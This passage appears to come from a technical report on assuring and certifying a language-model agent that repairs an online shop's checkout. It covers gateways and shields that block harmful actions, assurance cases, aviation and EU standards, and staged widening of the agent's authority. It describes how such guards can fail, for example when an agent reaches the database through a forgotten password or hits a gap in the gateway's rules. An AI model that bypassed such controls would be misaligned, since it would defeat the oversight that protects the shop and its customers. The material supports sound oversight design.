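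Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the usual cycle of writing and checking software, in which people observe how the software behaves in operation, limit the damage when it misbehaves, and correct the requirements, the system model or the checker. This suits errors that are frequent and reversible. People would have to observe the software for far too long to check an outage rate of 1 in 10,000, and they would discover a deleted database too late to prevent the loss. Krentsel and colleagues recognise that successful operation doesn't prove correctness, and they recommend releasing changes to a few users first and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions.

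## Assurance cases and certification for operation

Nobody can show that the requirements and the system model are complete, but someone still has to decide whether the software may run unsupervised. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out the reasons for such a decision in an assurance case, which a regulator or independent assessor examines.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument leads from the evidence to the top claim in steps, each deriving one claim from more detailed ones. A strong case should also be indefeasible, meaning it answers every credible doubt that could overturn its conclusion, so reviewers deliberately look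 for such doubts.

### An assurance case for the checkout

Suppose the shop wants its agent to handle slow-checkout incidents without human approval. The agent may roll back at once, or scale once and then roll back. The top claim covers the next three months and has three parts. The agent will never delete the orders database. Each incident will have at least a 99% probability of passing without an outage. The agent will have at least a 90% probability of restoring the response time within 30 minutes.

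| Claim | Evidence | Basis | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway allows no call that deletes the orders | A solver finds no such call among the permitted ones | Proof | "Delete" may not cover overwriting the orders |
| The agent has no other route to the database | Engineers review its passwords and network rules | Judgement | A log may contain a forgotten password |
| Every permitted course of action avoids an outage with a probability of at least 0.99 | A model checker computes a worst case of 0.99003 | Proof | The system model may omit another controller |
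| Scaling and rollback each cause an outage in at most 0.5% of cases | 598 uses of each without an outage | Statistics | Future releases may differ from past ones |
| The agent restores the response time in time in at least 90% of incidents | 29 realistic test incidents, all resolved within 30 minutes | Statistics | Real incidents may be harder than the tests |
| The requirements cover everything important | Operations and customer-service staff review them | Judgement | A rule may be missing |

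Each proof depends on the row below it. Blocking deletion at the gateway doesn't help if the agent can bypass the gateway, and the worst case of 0.99003 holds only if the outage rates are right.

The sample sizes come from the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence. The case needs bounds on two outage rates, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%. If the shop permitted only an immediate rollback, it could accept an outage rate of up to 1%, and 299 rollbacks without an outage would be enough. Narrower permissions therefore reduce the evidence the shop needs.

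A reviewer might point out that version 42 stores orders in a new format. If all 598 rollbacks went back to versions that could read the stored orders, they are no evidence that a rollback from version 42 would work. The shop can add a precondition that the older version must read a sample of current orders in a test cluster before the rollback. The claim then covers only rollbacks that pass this test, and an engineer handles the others.

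### Assuring only the safeguards

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to AI components. In the dependability perspective, the assurance case does not rely on the AI component. The language model may propose anything, and conventionally engineered guards, such as the gateway, must prevent harm. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to justify confidence in the AI component itself through training, testing and built-in restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby regard these as the ends of a spectrum, and their own approach is close to the dependability end.

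One of their reasons is that testing can justify more confidence in an ordinary program, such as the gateway, than in a language model. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a test without failures, on its own, gives only an even chance that the system will run for equally long again without failing. But engineers can also study the design of an ordinary program. If this makes them 95% confident that it contains no faults, there is at least a 95% chance that it will never fail because of one, and the tests only have to address the 5% chance that it does contain faults. With such prior confidence, n hours without a failure make another 10n likely. Testing the gateway for 1,000 hours (six weeks) without a failure would then support about 14 months of operation, and if those months were also free of failures, they would support years more. Nobody understands a language model's weights well enough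 to have such confidence before testing.

Engineers can get the gateway certified by verifying that the specification meets the shop's requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that anything else in the program, such as an unused debugging interface in a library, is harmless.

The approach works best if the guard can observe the situation without AI. This is possible for an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a certain area, because a conventional navigation system can determine its position. A self-driving car needs machine learning to recognise pedestrians, so its guard may miss the same pedestrian that the driving system misses. Self-managing software is mostly like the aircraft, since ordinary code can read the number of pods, their version and their memory use. But when a rule depends on the meaning of a text, such as a release note, the guard has the same problem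 as the car's.

### What the safeguards leave open

Guards can stop an agent from making a harmful repair but can't ensure that it finds a good one. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, warn that badly chosen constraints can leave a system "safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous". They add that a system's reliability depends heavily on its least reliable component.

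Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard can reduce availability. If a self-driving car has a simple emergency brake as its guard, the main controller may have to avoid a safe and efficient manoeuvre because it would trigger the brake. They conclude that engineers must design the layers together, which already requires some knowledge of how the AI component behaves.

Unless the guard is perfect, evidence about the language model also matters for rare hazards. Suppose the gateway wrongly lets through 1 in 10,000 harmful calls. If the language model proposes one harmful call a year, the shop can expect one accident in 10,000 years. If it proposes 100 a day, the shop can expect between three and four accidents a year. This calculation treats the gateway's errors as random. A real gateway's errors come from particular gaps, and a language model that proposes many different harmful calls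 is more likely to hit one. If nobody wrote a rule for a hazard, the only protection may be that the language model rarely proposes actions that would cause it.

The two sides are therefore right about different claims. "The agent never deletes the orders" needs no evidence about the language model if a proof covers the gateway and the agent has no other route. "The agent restores the response time" does need such evidence, and a few thousand tests can support a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 at best. In the shop's case, only the claim about response time relies on the language model. If that claim is false, customers wait longer, but the shop loses no orders. Farrell and colleagues likewise suggest that AI may for now belong in the parts of a system that aren't safety-critical.

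### What certifiers accept

No authority certifies the software of an ordinary online shop. The main standards apply to aircraft, industrial equipment and vehicles, but they show what assessors would ask if similar software managed the servers of an air traffic control centre.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, assumes explicitly specified behaviour, code that engineers can trace to requirements, and deterministic tests. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to individual requirements. Testers must also measure how much of the code their tests have run, but this measure loses its value for a neural network because every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Determinism is a smaller problem than traceability for a language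 model, since a company can make the output of a fixed version repeatable.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four integrity levels. Its 2010 edition lists both dynamic reconfiguration and the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" for levels 2 to 4. Self-managing software is therefore hard to justify under this standard even without a language model.

Aviation authorities have begun to accept machine learning in small steps. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after deployment, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and will at first approve only learned AI. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to demonstrate compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The tool belongs to assurance level D, where A is the most critical level. According to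 Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first exclude levels A and B and accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, in which developers supply the correct answer for each example.

The industry's own standard for machine learning, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, has similar limits. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft that covers only non-adaptive, supervised learning up to level C, in aircraft and air traffic management. Current language models would probably fall outside it because their developers also use reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. The committee planned to publish the first issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

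EASA has also proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, which contain what it calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply this general framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a person present, and it accepted comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) still listed large language models among the emerging technologies to discuss at a September event.

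Outside aviation, ISO/IEC TS 22440 will give guidance on AI and functional safety. Its scope, as published by BSI, the British standards body, covers all types of AI unless the text specifies otherwise. The vote on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, already requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety).

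| Standard or guidance | Status | Language models | Systems that change in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In use | Not excluded by name, but they can't meet its traceability assumptions | Changed software needs new verification |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition | AI for correcting faults not recommended above level 1 | Dynamic reconfiguration not recommended above level 1 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Probably outside the first issue | Excluded if the component keeps learning |
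| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Not settled: EASA still lists them as an emerging technology | EASA initially accepts only offline learning |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | In scope in principle | Not excluded by the published scope |
| UL 4600 | Published | Not excluded, but only in autonomous vehicles | Allowed if the safety case stays up to date |

The easiest way to get approval for a system that uses a language model is to keep the model out of the parts that need approval. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the published forerunner of TS 22440, covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. EASA also proposes that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This principle would suit a language model that writes plans for a separate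 verifier, as long as the verifier checks everything that safety depends on.

Wider acceptance may take a long time. A final report for the US government, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence. Farrell and colleagues consider existing standards poorly suited to adaptive and learning systems, and estimate that broad regulatory acceptance is more than 20 years away. However, their roadmap comes from a June 2024 workshop, and AI has advanced quickly since then.

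### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services, data centres and the internet's domain name system. According to the Act's recitals, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but isn't necessary for the infrastructure to function. One of their examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

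An agent that rolls back an online shop's checkout would therefore probably not be high-risk on this ground, even if the shop rents its servers from a cloud provider, but one that could switch off the fire alarms in the provider's data centre might be.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, technical documentation, automatic records, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including critical digital infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

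The Act allows for systems that keep changing. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A company could therefore describe in advance how it will test and introduce a new version of its language model. If the supplier replaces the model without warning, the company can hardly rely on this exception.

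### The evidence for 22 operations systems

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for operations systems by the setting in which researchers evaluated them:

| Grade | Setting | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Design or proposal without a test | Whether it works |
| E1 | Benchmark, including artificial faults | How it handles natural failures |
| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed offline | How it performs without hindsight |
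| E3 | User study, silent operation alongside people, or deployment | Whether outcomes improve |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | Other systems and conditions |

The grade applies only to the component the researchers tested. If a company deploys a data-collection program but tests the language model's diagnosis only offline, the deployment does not count toward the diagnosis's grade.

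Their audit covers 22 systems based on language models, drawn from literature up to August 2026. Fourteen only gave advice or analysed data that people or fixed programs had supplied. Six chose their own queries but had read-only access. None worked at the level where a person approves each action. Two made changes on their own authority within fixed limits. Twelve of the 22 had E3 evidence, but most of it concerned advice or investigation.

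Only Nissist and STRATUS made changes. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the actions its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers. It was evaluated in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS, the system with the undo agent, was evaluated only on benchmarks. Neither has E4 evidence, so the audit contains no controlled measurement of what happens when a language model directly changes a production system.

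The only E4 result in the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed is for Narya, an older system that predicts failures and takes preventive measures to protect virtual machines. Its developers measured outcomes in production over 15 months. Zhao and colleagues attribute this strong evidence to Narya's small set of actions and clear safety conditions. They add that evidence usually gets thinner as a system's authority grows, because an experiment with real changes exposes customers to the errors it is meant to measure.

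The grades rank settings, not amounts of evidence. Even if Nissist had handled all five incidents perfectly, its failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. STRATUS has a lower grade than Nissist but many more test runs. The audit shows that published evidence doesn't yet support letting commercial agents make changes. It doesn't show how many companies already do so, because it excludes systems known only from marketing.

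A benchmark score can also overstate what a system understands. On OpenRCA 2.0, which contains 500 failures, agents named the correct service in 76.0% of cases. The rate fell to 61.5% when they also had to show a verified causal path, and to 20.7% when they had to find all the causes. An agent that names the correct service for the wrong reason may still choose the wrong repair.

### When the supplier changes the language model

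Suppose the supplier replaces the shop's language model two months after approval. The effect on the assurance case depends on the type of evidence:

| Evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the gateway, contracts and shield | Still valid, since their trusted base excludes the language model |
| Stored plans that passed verification | Still valid |
| Outage rates of scaling and rollback | Valid only if the new language model uses these actions in similar situations |
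| The 29 successful test incidents | No longer enough to support the claim |
| Conformal thresholds and learned predictions of violations | The shop must calibrate them again |
| Reviews of the requirements | Still useful, but the new language model may use permitted actions in ways nobody considered |

The outage rates depend partly on which releases the language model rolls back. They are the easiest to misjudge because they seem to describe only the cluster. If the old model rolled back only releases less than a day old and the new one also rolls back month-old releases, the new one may encounter many more incompatible data formats, and the old rate of 0.5% no longer applies. The shop can keep the evidence valid by limiting rollbacks to releases less than a day old.

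The shop may also be able to reuse some of the 29 tests. If the new language model makes the same decision from the same recorded information, the old result is still relevant, and the shop can concentrate on the cases where the decisions differ. This works for a planner that chooses one action, but once an agent makes a different query, the recording may not contain the information it asks for, so the shop has to run the incident again.

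This assumes that the shop notices the change. It could send the same 100 prompts to the language model every day and compare the answers. If an update independently changes each answer with a probability of 5%, the chance of seeing at least one difference is about 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). The comparison needs repeatable output, or ordinary variation will cause constant false alarms. The shop would not need this check if it ran a fixed version of the model itself.

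Under EASA's aviation guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, approval doesn't automatically carry over when the hardware or software that runs a trained component changes. The change requires an analysis of which assurance objectives need new evidence. Farrell and colleagues recommend a live assurance case that is continually updated with results from monitors and tests. ENTRUST had already put this idea into practice for conventional controllers.

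### Widening authority in stages

Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. For the shop, scaling is a better first choice than rolling back. The agent can then gain authority in stages:

1. **Replay.** The agent works on recorded incidents, and engineers compare its choices with their own. A recording can't show what a different repair would have done.
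2. **Shadow mode.** The agent investigates live incidents and records what it would do, but has no write access.
3. **Approved actions.** The agent prepares a repair with its preconditions, expected result and undo procedure, and an engineer approves it.
4. **Limited operation.** The agent acts alone on a small part of the service, such as one of six checkout pods.
5. **Closed loop.** The agent carries out pre-approved, reversible actions on the whole service, and people handle the exceptions.

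Zhao and colleagues propose a review before each increase in the agent's authority. The review should establish which tools the agent can call, which of them change anything, what facts support the agent's claims, how it expresses uncertainty, and what confirms recovery or triggers an undo. The evidence must also come from a stage that matches the new authority, so a benchmark result can justify shadow mode but not unattended repairs in production.

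The main practical difficulty is the time needed to collect real incidents. If checkout slows down once a week, collecting 29 of them takes almost seven months, and the supplier may replace the language model before then. The shop can keep using the old model until it has tested the new one, but only if the supplier still offers the old one.

The agent's authority must also be easy to withdraw. Zhao and colleagues advise returning the agent to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or the available measurements change, and keeping it there until replay and limited operation have provided new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a warning signal called a safety performance indicator, which measures a lesser claim than the main one. For example, a self-driving car might record each time it comes within a metre of a pedestrian, which gives warning before a collision. The shop could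 count how often the shield rejects the agent's proposals. If rejections rise from 2% to 10%, the guards may still have prevented all harm, but the language model no longer behaves as it did when the shop approved it.

The shop can give the agent different levels of authority for different tasks. Zhao and colleagues expect higher authority to consist of many narrow permissions instead of one general permission. The agent might scale checkout on its own, need approval for a rollback, and have only read access to the database. If a new version of the language model starts to misjudge releases, the shop can remove the agent from rollbacks and let it continue scaling.
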